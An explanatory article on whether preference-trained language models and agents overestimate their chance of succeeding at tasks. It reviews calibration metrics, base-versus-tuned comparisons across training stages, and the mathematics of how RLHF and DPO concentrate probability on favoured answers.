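# Do preference-trained language models overestimate their own chances of succeeding at tasks?

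## What it means for a model to predict its own success

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when it is connected to tools, such as a file editor and a command line, and can work through many steps without human intervention. Developers now give agents whole software repairs, so it helps to know beforehand how likely a repair is to work. The model can estimate this itself, but its estimate is often too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed repair to an authentication service. A model estimated the chance of success at 72% before any code was written, 78% partway through, and 92% once the patch was finished. A further review, with instructions to look for bugs, still produced an estimate of 85%.

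People and programs act on a model's stated chance of success. A developer who reads that a patch has a 92% chance of working may merge it without checking, and a system that assigns work to models may never pass the job to a stronger one. The question is whether language models trained on human preferences generally overestimate their chances at tasks, and whether that training is the reason. There is some reason to suspect so. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this training (about 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are right) and that the training damages calibration even where it improves accuracy. But repairing software is very different from answering multiple-choice questions, so the same may not be true there.

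### Four claims that need separate evidence

Developers first train a base model to predict text and then tune it in one or more further stages. The statement "preference training makes models overconfident about tasks" contains at least three claims about the tuned model, and the practical worry adds a fourth.

1. Tuned models overestimate their chances. Estimates and results from tuned models are enough to check this.
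2. Tuning causes the overestimate. Now the researcher also needs the base model, and has to put the same question to both.
3. The preference stage in particular causes it. That takes two saved copies of the model, one from just before preference training and one from just after.
4. The overestimate leads to worse decisions. Somebody has to record which tasks the agent took on, when it asked for help and when it stopped.

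A tuned model could have inherited its optimism from the base model, or picked it up in a training stage that had nothing to do with preferences. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found something like the second case when asking six base models and their tuned versions whether a person or an AI had written a given German text. The tuned versions were worse on average at telling the two apart. In the two model families with a saved copy from each stage, the change came during supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, before any preference training. Tuning also fixed several base models' poor judgments of whether negated statements were true. Neither task involves self-prediction, so these results don't bear directly on confidence, but they show how comparing only the first and last models could lead researchers to attribute a change to the wrong stage.

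An agent can also overestimate its chances of success and still turn down the right jobs, if it is cautious enough. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) therefore recorded both estimates and choices in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They found that the estimates were too high, but that the choices were roughly rational given those estimates.

Kaddour and colleagues tested three finished commercial models, and Barkan and colleagues tested released models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, so neither study can compare an agent with its own base model. Such a comparison would be hard to run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training models after their initial phase, describes a model whose search queries were malformed before supervised fine-tuning, so every attempt failed the format check. An agent that cannot issue a valid command has a success rate of zero,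 and its confidence is of little interest. Comparisons of base and tuned models have mostly used short answers, so the causal claim about agents depends on how far those results apply to them.

### From base model to tuned model

A base model is trained only to predict the next token of text, much of it from web pages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this differs from doing what a user wants. Much later work has followed the steps they used to tune OpenAI's GPT-3.

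Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came first. Contractors wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. For preference training, the contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict which output people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then pushed the language model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A correct answer scores higher only if the judge prefers correct answers, and *What Broke & Why* warns that such judges "can be flattered and fooled". *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, usually called DPO, that takes less compute. It drops the reinforcement learning and trains the model on the preferences directly.

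Correctness-reward training, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the judge with a checker. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), for instance, a fixed rule compares the model's answer with the known one, and the result is the reward. For code, the checker can run tests. A wrong answer gets no reward however persuasive it is, but the basic form of this training also doesn't reward the model for honestly estimating its chances of success.

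Developers combine these stages in different ways. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained an open model with SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order and released a copy from every stage, along with variants trained with RLVR directly from the base model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) puts reinforcement learning before DPO and finishes with a stage that aligns the model to a written charter. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference tuning when they train for agent work or for problems with checkable answers. If an agent trained without a preference stage still overestimates its chances, preference training can't explain that agent's overconfidence. Anthropic still collects preference data, however, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection among the jobs it gives to crowd workers.

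*Apertus 1.5* also shows why it matters to compare copies of a model from before and after each training stage. In its larger version, reinforcement learning cut the average chat response from 367 tokens to 253, and DPO then raised it to 495. Someone who compared only the SFT and DPO copies would see that responses got longer, but not that reinforcement learning had shortened them. Confidence could likewise rise in one stage and fall in another.

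Even with every copy available, the comparisons do not perfectly isolate the effects of tuning. The Olmo developers deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the last parts of base training, so their base model had already seen the kind of text used in tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that SFT for the short-answer "Instruct" branch of Olmo 3 starts from a model that had already been through SFT on reasoning examples, rather than from the base model. The difference between base and Instruct therefore includes two rounds of SFT.

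### Reading a confidence figure, and choosing when to ask

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probability it gives to its own output, called the answer probability, without asking it to state how sure it is. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this for multiple-choice questions by reading the probability of each option's letter. For open questions, they showed the model a proposed answer with two options, (A) True and (B) False, and read the probability of (A), which they called P(True).

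The alternative is stated confidence, where the model writes a number or a verbal rating. A prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and offers ten phrases, from "No chance" (probabilities up to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 and above).

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, and that users and downstream programs see only the text. Answer probabilities also become harder to interpret as outputs grow. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with length unless the researcher corrects for that. When many different responses would be right, the probability of any one of them is also not the model's probability of success. For example, an agent may use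 dozens of commands to finish a repair, and a different set might have worked just as well. Studies of agents therefore rely mostly on stated confidence, while the classic comparisons of base and tuned models rely mostly on answer probabilities.

P(True) applies to one particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues also defined a measure that needs only the question. P(IK), "probability that I know", is the probability that the model will answer correctly when it samples a response. To estimate it, they added a small output unit to the model and trained it, together with the rest of the model, on the number of correct answers among 30 samples for each question. P(IK) therefore predicts performance, which doesn't always require knowledge. For example, a model that picks integers at random would be right about three times in four when asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100.

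A trained predictor might also learn only which questions are hard for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability trained on different text, and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's. Self-prediction in the strict sense requires this advantage, because the same forecast can be right for one model and badly wrong for another. In *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success on the same task from a command-line benchmark. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

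Kaddour and colleagues extended P(IK) to agents as P(IS), "probability that I succeed". This is the probability that an agent built on a given model completes a given task, conditional on the information available when the question is asked. The "I" is again used loosely, since in their experiments one agent attempted the task and another, running on the same model, made the estimate.

The information available to the estimator changes as the work goes on. An in-advance estimate is made before the attempt, but how much the model can see at that point varies. Suvarna and colleagues gave the model only the task description, while Kaddour and colleagues let it read the code, though not run or change it. During the work, the estimator can see what the agent has tried so far. An after-the-fact estimate is made when the work is finished but the result is still unknown, so it is closer to reviewing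 than to forecasting.

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. On a short coding problem, such a model could solve the whole task in its working and then present its judgment of the finished solution as a forecast. To prevent this, Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget to zero for their single-step tasks.

### Measuring the error on ten tasks

"Overconfidence" has more than one meaning in this field. The overconfidence gap is a model's mean predicted success minus its actual success rate. The overconfidence test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 measures whether the model reads the documentation for an unfamiliar command before running it. Opus 5 comes close to the top score. This is useful to know about an agent, but the test involves no predicted probability, so a model could pass it and still predict success far more often than it succeeds.

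Take ten tasks, of which a model completes four. Three imaginary models have this same record and differ only in their estimates.

| Model | Estimates | Overconfidence gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 on every task | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 on every task | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 on the four successes, 0.7 on the six failures | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1 |

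The gap for Model A is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Model C's mean estimate is (4 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.7) / 10 = 0.78, so its gap is 0.38. Because the gap is a difference of averages, errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, a model that gave 0.1 to every success and 0.6 to every failure would also have a gap of zero.

Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents most of that cancelling. The researcher sorts the estimates into bins, takes the absolute difference between the mean estimate and the success rate in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of tasks. In the table, each distinct estimate has its own bin. Model C is 0.1 too low on its four successes and 0.7 too high on its six failures, so its ECE is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.46. ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins. If each task has its own bin, Model B's ECE rises from 0 to 0.48 with the same estimates.

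The Brier score, which doesn't require bins, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the estimate and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. Model A scores (4 × 0.2² + 6 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would score by answering 0.5 to everything.

Unlike the figures so far, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, isolates discrimination, the ability to tell one task from another. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The ten tasks contain 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. Model C gives the success a higher estimate in all 24 and scores 1, while A and B tie on every pair and score 0.5, the same as guessing. Discrimination is separate from calibration, since adding the same amount to every estimate can change calibration but doesn't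 change AUROC.

Model B is perfectly calibrated overall and has the best Brier score of the three, but its predictions don't help in choosing between tasks. In one of the experiments by Barkan and colleagues, each success earns a dollar and each failure costs one, so a task is worth attempting when the chance of success is above 0.5. With these stakes, Model B would decline all ten tasks and earn nothing. With a threshold of 0.3, it would accept all ten and lose two dollars, as Model A does with a threshold of 0.5.

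In practice, a model may give the same estimate for every task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested an agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In a check on 64 tasks, with the model always choosing its most probable token, the agent's opening estimate of its chance of success was exactly 0.50 every time, so it couldn't indicate which chores the agent would fail. The estimate was also about 30 percentage points too high, since the agent completed only about 20% of its episodes in the main test.

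With a threshold of 0.5, Model C also accepts every task and loses two dollars. Raising the threshold to 0.8 makes it accept only the four tasks it can do, so it earns four dollars. Subtracting 0.38 from each estimate has the same effect at the original threshold, because the estimates become 0.52 and 0.32. The subtraction also closes the gap between the model's average estimate and its success rate, and lowers its Brier score to 0.15. Either correction has to be set using past results, and works only while new tasks resemble the old ones. Neither would help Model A choose among tasks, because it gives all ten the same estimate.

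## Calibration before and after tuning

On short questions, the probabilities that base models give to their answers tend to match how often the answers are right, even though nobody trained the models for this. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found this calibration in large base models answering multiple-choice questions, and found that models tuned on human feedback were overconfident. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed a similar loss of calibration between the model's base and tuned versions. In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) took both results as given and asked how tuning makes calibration worse. The answer depends partly on why base models are calibrated in the first place.

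### Why predicting text can calibrate answers

During base training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that position, called cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90%, about 2.3 if it was 10%, and about 6.9 if it was 0.1%. Confident mistakes therefore add a large loss, and over many predictions the average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

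That explains good calibration when the whole answer is one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Calibration on open-ended questions is harder to explain, because the loss depends only on the tokens, and different tokens can give the same answer, as in "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that base training should calibrate the answers too. To measure this, they sample 50 responses to a question, group them by meaning, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses mean "Paris", confidence is 70%. If the model is calibrated, the largest group's answer is right on 70% of the questions where confidence is 70%.

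Suppose a base model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Making every wording of its top answer slightly less likely on those questions, so that confidence drops to 60%, would lower the loss. Counting only the split between the top answer and everything else, the average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696 at 70% confidence and −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.673 at 60%. Base training is designed to find such reductions, so if the model stays overconfident, training has failed to make an easy one.

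The same reasoning works for any level of confidence. On questions where the model has confidence c and accuracy a, we can multiply the probability of every wording of its favourite answer by e^τ, then rescale so that all the probabilities still add up to 1. As τ increases from 0, the average loss initially changes at a rate of c − a. If c is larger than a, a slightly negative τ lowers the loss, and if c is smaller, a slightly positive τ does. If they are equal, no value of τ lowers it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any way of grouping responses, a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss.

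The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the correction. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that it will if the correction is easy to learn, but they can prove only weaker versions of this claim.

How easy the correction is depends on what the model can predict about itself. It writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely it has to adjust the probability of its first token, whether that is "Paris", "It's" or "The". This requires some internal estimate of how likely each answer is before any of it is written. Such self-prediction is limited to what the model will answer. It doesn't require identifying the right answer or predicting whether the model will succeed.

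The condition is easy to meet when the question is the capital of France, but often not when it requires a long calculation, because the model can't tell which answer it will reach until it has done the working. The theory therefore predicts good calibration when a base model answers directly, but doesn't guarantee it when the model writes out its reasoning first (a chain of thought). It also doesn't guarantee good calibration after RLHF, DPO or correctness-reward training, which don't use cross-entropy loss on text in this way. Supervised fine-tuning does use that loss, so the theory covers it, but only for questions that resemble the training data. Even a base model may be poorly calibrated on unusual questions. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of TruthfulQA, a test based on common human misconceptions.

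### Where the theory holds and where it fails

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The questions covered school arithmetic, competition-style mathematics, trivia, and facts chosen because they were hard for earlier GPT models. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models were as well calibrated as large ones. Many of the tuned versions were poorly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

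Model size can matter when calibration is measured differently. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* that larger Pythia models had lower calibration error on multiple-choice questions, although all of them scored barely above chance.

Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they used a chain of thought. On school arithmetic, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but enough of the other samples gave different answers to keep its share well below 100%. Tuned models with a chain of thought were also underconfident on school arithmetic, but overconfident on the harder problems. So tuning doesn't always produce overconfidence, and chain of thought can upset a model's calibration even without tuning.

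A further experiment tested the condition. The researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to reproduce the model's distribution of final answers directly from the question. For chain-of-thought answers, the add-on had to give the model's eventual answer without the intermediate reasoning. The original models were well calibrated where the add-on came close to this distribution and badly calibrated where it did not, which was mostly with chain of thought. This matches the theory's prediction, although the test covered only one model family and one set of arithmetic problems.

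Later work complicates the result on chain of thought. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) compared four ways of measuring confidence in long, worked answers, using 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions. Only agreement among sampled answers stayed well calibrated, which suggests that long reasoning does not make this measure poorly calibrated in every tuned model. However, the procedure differed from the earlier one because the models judged each multiple-choice option separately, and this part of the study included no base models.

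### How much tuning and the chat format each add

A tuned model normally receives its input in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant, but a base model doesn't. A simple comparison of the two therefore changes both the model and the format, and either change could cause a loss of calibration.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effects of tuning and the chat template in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested six base models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and then tested the tuned versions with and without the template. The first three columns of figures below give the expected calibration error (ECE) when confidence was measured by the probability the model assigned to each option's letter. The last two give the error when the model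 had to state its confidence as a percentage.

| Model | Base, letter | Tuned, letter, no template | Tuned, letter, template | Base, stated | Tuned, stated, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
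| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

On the letter measure, tuning alone raised ECE by 13 percentage points on average, and the template added another 2.7. The effect of tuning varied widely between models, adding 2 points to the larger Llama model's ECE and 32 to the smaller Gemma's. Tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average without the template, but the models' confidence rose much more.

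Gemma 3 4B shows how extreme this can get. With the template it chose the right option 58% of the time and had an ECE of 0.42, which is about what a model would score if it were certain of every choice. (This fits a calculation on the chosen option only. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering all four options, but that would give such a model about 0.21.)

Other comparisons also found worse calibration after tuning. He and colleagues compared Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their tuned versions on seven kinds of multiple-choice task, and the tuned version had the higher average ECE at every size. Müller and colleagues found the same in most of the model families they tested. Many tuned models put almost all their probability on one letter whatever the question, so the probability no longer helped to tell a safe answer from a doubtful one. Mistral's models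 were an exception, and two families of reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, were about as well calibrated as their base models or better.

He and colleagues also explain that the prompt can spoil such comparisons, because a base model can look badly calibrated just because the prompt doesn't show the expected answer format. The probability that a model answers "A" is the probability that it begins with a letter at all, multiplied by the probability that the letter is "A" if it does. Without examples, base models are often more likely to begin with other words, so every letter gets a low probability and the model looks underconfident. Five worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this.

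### Stated percentages and the model's own answers

Base models lose their good calibration when they have to state their confidence as a number. In the stated-percentage test, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked the model how confident it was, from 0% to 100%, that the option was correct. Only one option in four is right, so the stated confidence should average 25%. The base models' ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.52 and was above 0.25 for five of the six, which is possible here only if the model overestimates at least some of the time.

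The same base models were much better calibrated on P(True), with ECEs from 0.02 to 0.19. On the same questions and answers, Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.04 by P(True) and 0.52 by stated percentage. A base model has not been trained to report its confidence, so the percentage it writes may be little more than a number that looks plausible in context.

Tuning made the stated percentages less well calibrated in all six models. Average ECE rose from 0.39 for the base models to 0.61 for the tuned ones with the template. This comparison is the most directly relevant to agents, whose estimates are mostly stated percentages. Tuning accounts for part of the error, but the base models' error was already large.

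Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then changed who appeared to have given the answer, placing it either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. Tuned models were more confident in the answer when it appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 percentage points on P(True), 18 in stated percentages and 27 when they chose from verbal ratings such as "high". In stated percentages, the effect was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

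The same effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose stated percentages were 11 points higher for answers in its own turn than for answers in the user's turn. It also appeared on school arithmetic and on questions with no listed options. A model that deferred to the user would instead give the user's answers higher percentages.

The researchers inserted every option into the assistant's turn, including ones the model would never have chosen, so most of these "own" answers were not the model's. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but depending on the measure, the average total was between 198% and 315% for options in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% for options in the user's message. One prompt also said "your answer" and the other "the answer", so the position of the text may not explain the whole difference.

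When an agent reviews its own work, that work usually appears in its transcript as its own output. If the effect carries over from short answers, the agent's review would be more favourable than a review of the same work from someone else. The experiment can't show which training stage causes the effect, because it compared two prompts rather than two training stages.

### Wrong answers with near certainty

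ECE averages over all answers, but for a system that accepts only high-confidence answers, the problem is the wrong answers it accepts. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their tuned versions, and counted the wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which adjusts for length.

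The tuned models gave 10 to 35 times as many confident wrong answers as their base models. The last two columns below, calculated from the same counts, show how many of the high-confidence answers were right.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | High-confidence answers right, base | High-confidence answers right, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 96% | 75% |
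| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 97% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 96% | 77% |

The multiples exaggerate the change somewhat, because tuned models give more high-confidence answers, both right and wrong. The base version of Qwen3-8B reached 0.95 confidence on 1,935 questions and the tuned version on 6,908. The error rate among those answers rose about tenfold, from 2.6% to 25.6%, while the number of wrong answers rose 35-fold. At this threshold, the base models were right at least 96% of the time, but three of the five tuned models were right only about 75% of the time.

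Repeated sampling didn't expose most of these errors. When Huang and colleagues asked the same questions ten more times with some randomness, the tuned models gave the same wrong answer again for 68% of their confident errors. Mistral's tuned models kept their calibration on Müller and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, but on Huang and colleagues' questions they made 14 and 10 times as many confident errors as their base models. Those were the two smallest increases among the tuned models.

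The direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size. The tuned models in this comparison were 8 to 11 points less accurate than their base models, so they had more wrong answers to be confident about. That explains little of the increase in confident errors, since the total number of wrong answers rose by less than a quarter. But when Huang and colleagues break the results down by question set, accuracy rises with tuning, for instance from 49% to 62% for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia. They also report three different totals of confident errors for the base version of that model (38, 23 and 63) on what they describe as the same questions.

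Mean token probability is also a questionable substitute for a predicted chance of success, because it depends on how the model phrases its answers. After supervised fine-tuning, a version of Mistral-7B started to answer in sentences of around 11 tokens, and ordinary words such as "the" and "official", which other words could easily have replaced, pulled its average below the 0.95 threshold. This left it with only 13 confident errors, against 186 for its base model, without making it more cautious. With the threshold at 0.80, it had more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

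The attempt to rule out the chat template is weaker still. Huang and colleagues removed the template from three tuned models and report that confident errors were still 4.1 to 6.0 times as common as in the base models, but by their own counts the upper figure should be 13.7, for Mistral-7B. They attribute most of the effect to the models' weights, yet removing the template cut the tuned models' confident errors by 47% to 83%. The bare prompt also lacked the instruction and two worked examples in the base models' prompt, although they call the two prompts identical, and He and colleagues had shown how much examples can matter. The comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues is better evidence of the template's effect.

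### Which training stage raises confidence

To separate the stages of tuning, four of these groups also tested the copies in between, though they measured different things.

| Study | Model and stages | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral-7B, then Zephyr (SFT, DPO) | Better calibrated than after DPO | Clearly miscalibrated |
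| He and colleagues | Mistral-7B, then Zephyr (SFT, DPO) | Confidence unchanged | Sharp rise in confidence |
| He and colleagues | Llama 7B, then AlpacaFarm (SFT, RLHF) | Confidence rises | Confidence rises further |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, then Tülu 3 (SFT, DPO, RLVR) | Confident errors rise from 63 to 258 | Confident errors rise to 621 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 7B (SFT, RLHF) | Calibration worsens | No significant change |

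The Zephyr results are the strongest evidence against preference training, because the model's confidence stays steady during supervised fine-tuning and then jumps when DPO begins. But the two Zephyr rows describe the same training recipe, and the Mistral model that Huang and colleagues tracked, which made 13 confident errors after supervised fine-tuning and 655 after DPO, is also Zephyr. The three papers therefore agree partly because they studied the same model.

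Tülu 3, an openly documented series of tuned Llama models, is a useful check because its answers stay about three tokens long at every stage, so length can't distort the measure. Based on the shares Huang and colleagues report, its high-confidence answers were right 96% of the time in the base model, 92% after supervised fine-tuning, 88% after preference training with DPO, and 87% after correctness-reward training. The number of confident errors grew at each stage, reaching 852 at the end. In this series, supervised fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of high-confidence answers about as much as preference training did.

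Supervised fine-tuning can damage calibration even though it uses the same loss as base training. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument that this loss leads to calibration applies only to material like the training data, and only if training stops before the loss on unseen text begins to rise. Zhu and colleagues trained on a small set of examples three times, and calibration usually got worse with each pass. Examples that an OpenAI model had generated from 175 seed tasks harmed calibration more than the same number of examples written by volunteers, perhaps because the generated ones were so alike. Training only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, did much less harm than training the whole model.

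That last finding weakens the paper's best-known result, that RLHF added no significant miscalibration to a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, even after three passes. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the RLHF stage too, which may have prevented the change they were looking for. They also started RLHF from a copy that was already poorly calibrated, and they had GPT-4 rank the responses instead of people. Their result shows that a preference stage doesn't always make calibration worse, but it comes from one small model and can't outweigh the sharp changes in Zephyr.

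He et al. came closest to a controlled test of supervised fine-tuning against DPO. They used each method to train versions of Llama 7B on an easy artificial quiz, in which the model had to choose the one option out of four that matched a given word. Some versions learned only the answer format, such as beginning with a bracket, while others learned which option to choose, or both. The researchers then measured the models' confidence on MMLU, which is unrelated to the quiz.

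Training on the format alone left accuracy and confidence close to those of the base model. Training on the choice of option made the model overconfident on MMLU, whether by imitation or by DPO, and DPO on the choice produced the worst overconfidence. So preference training can cause overconfidence. But the preferences in this test were for right answers over wrong ones, not for responses that human judges liked. The cause here was training the model to favour one answer over another, which both methods do. Explanations based on human taste, such as judges rewarding a confident tone, need other evidence.

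### From short answers to long tasks

These researchers measured a model's confidence in a short answer, such as a letter, a name or a number, usually one the model had just produced or been shown. None of them asked a model whether it would complete a long task. An agent that estimates its chances of repairing a program has to allow for files it hasn't read, commands that may fail, and its own mistakes.

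The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues gives little reason to expect good calibration on tasks with many steps, even from a base model. In their theory, a base model is calibrated when it can anticipate its own answer before it starts to write. A page of arithmetic is enough to prevent this, and the outcome of a repair that takes dozens of steps is much harder to anticipate. So if a tuned agent overestimates its chances, we can't assume that its base model would have judged them correctly.

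Checking this directly would be difficult because base models perform poorly at extended work, and Müller and colleagues left them out of their tests of long answers for that reason. The closest available comparison is of stated percentages, where tuning increased an already large error. If agents follow the same pattern, a base model that could do the work would also overestimate its chances, and skipping preference tuning would remove only part of that overconfidence.

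## How preference training can raise confidence

Preference training could raise a model's confidence in two ways. It could concentrate probability on whichever answer the reward favours, so that an answer the model used to give 60% of the time becomes almost the only one it gives. It could also teach the model to sound sure, if the people or reward models that score its responses penalise expressions of doubt. Concentration directly changes answer probabilities. A penalty on doubt could also change the confidence a model states, which most studies of agents measure.

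### Concentrating probability on one answer

A reward model is an imperfect guide to what people want, so developers who use RLHF try to stop the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. They subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a constant, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The probabilities that maximise the expected reward minus this penalty follow a simple rule:

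new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The rule is easy to derive when there are only two possible answers. Let p₀ and p be the old and new probabilities of the first answer, and let d be its reward minus the reward of the second. The derivative of the penalised reward with respect to p is d − β[ln(p/(1−p)) − ln(p₀/(1−p₀))]. This is zero at the optimum, so the log-odds of the first answer are d/β higher than before.

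Suppose a model gives two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the first has a reward 0.5 higher, and β is 0.1. The odds of the first answer start at 1.5 to 1. Training multiplies them by exp(0.5/0.1) ≈ 148, which makes them about 223 to 1, a probability of 0.9955. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the first answer is correct. If the reward had favoured the second answer by the same amount, that answer's probability would have risen from 0.4 to 0.99.

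This can make calibration worse while accuracy improves. If the reward model favours the right answer on 80% of such questions, the tuned model will be right about 80% of the time but about 99% confident on all of them.

Developers usually fit reward models so that the chance of a rater preferring the first answer is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the reward difference. A difference of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a modest 62–38 split among raters, which becomes near-certainty in the trained model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work through a similar case, in which 80% of raters prefer one of two responses that start out equally likely. With β at 0.1, the top of the range they consider typical (0.01 to 0.1), the optimal model gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time.

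A much larger β would prevent most of this. With β at 1, the probability of the first answer in the example rises only from 0.60 to 0.71. Even then, the model's probabilities do not match the raters' preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) explains that they would match only if the starting model gave both answers equal probability. In the example, the starting model already favours the first answer, and training adds the raters' preference for it.

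Slocum and colleagues also changed the training objective by giving separate weights to the KL penalty's two effects, keeping the model close to its starting point and keeping its outputs varied. With more weight on variety, models were less overconfident and better calibrated on multiple-choice tests, which supports the idea that the usual objective contributes to overconfidence. Some loss of variety is useful, though, because a model can filter out noise in the preference data by following the majority preference. In the data used for their chat experiments, raters disagreed about 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is probably noise.

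The formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size, because it describes the end point of training, which real runs may not reach. At β = 0.01, for example, a reward difference of 0.5 would multiply the odds by about 5 × 10²¹.

### Why DPO can keep widening the gap

For each pair of chosen and rejected responses, DPO compares how much the log-probability of each has risen since training began. The margin, m, is the chosen response's rise minus the rejected one's, multiplied by β. The loss is −ln(1/(1 + exp(−m))), and the gradient that widens the margin is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(m)). This factor falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.12 when m reaches 2 and 0.018 when m reaches 4, but it never reaches zero.

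If raters disagreed and the data contained the same pair in both orders, the opposing pressures would balance at some finite margin. When each pair has only one label, nothing in the loss limits the margin. Huang and colleagues argue that this is why DPO produces so many confident errors (see the previous section). They suggest that on questions a model can't answer, it can still lower its loss by inflating the scores of the tokens it already scores highest.

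That argument proves only that the pressure to widen the margin never ends. A model can also widen the margin by making the rejected response less likely, without becoming more confident in anything else. Only experiments can show whether the pressure causes confident errors on unrelated questions.

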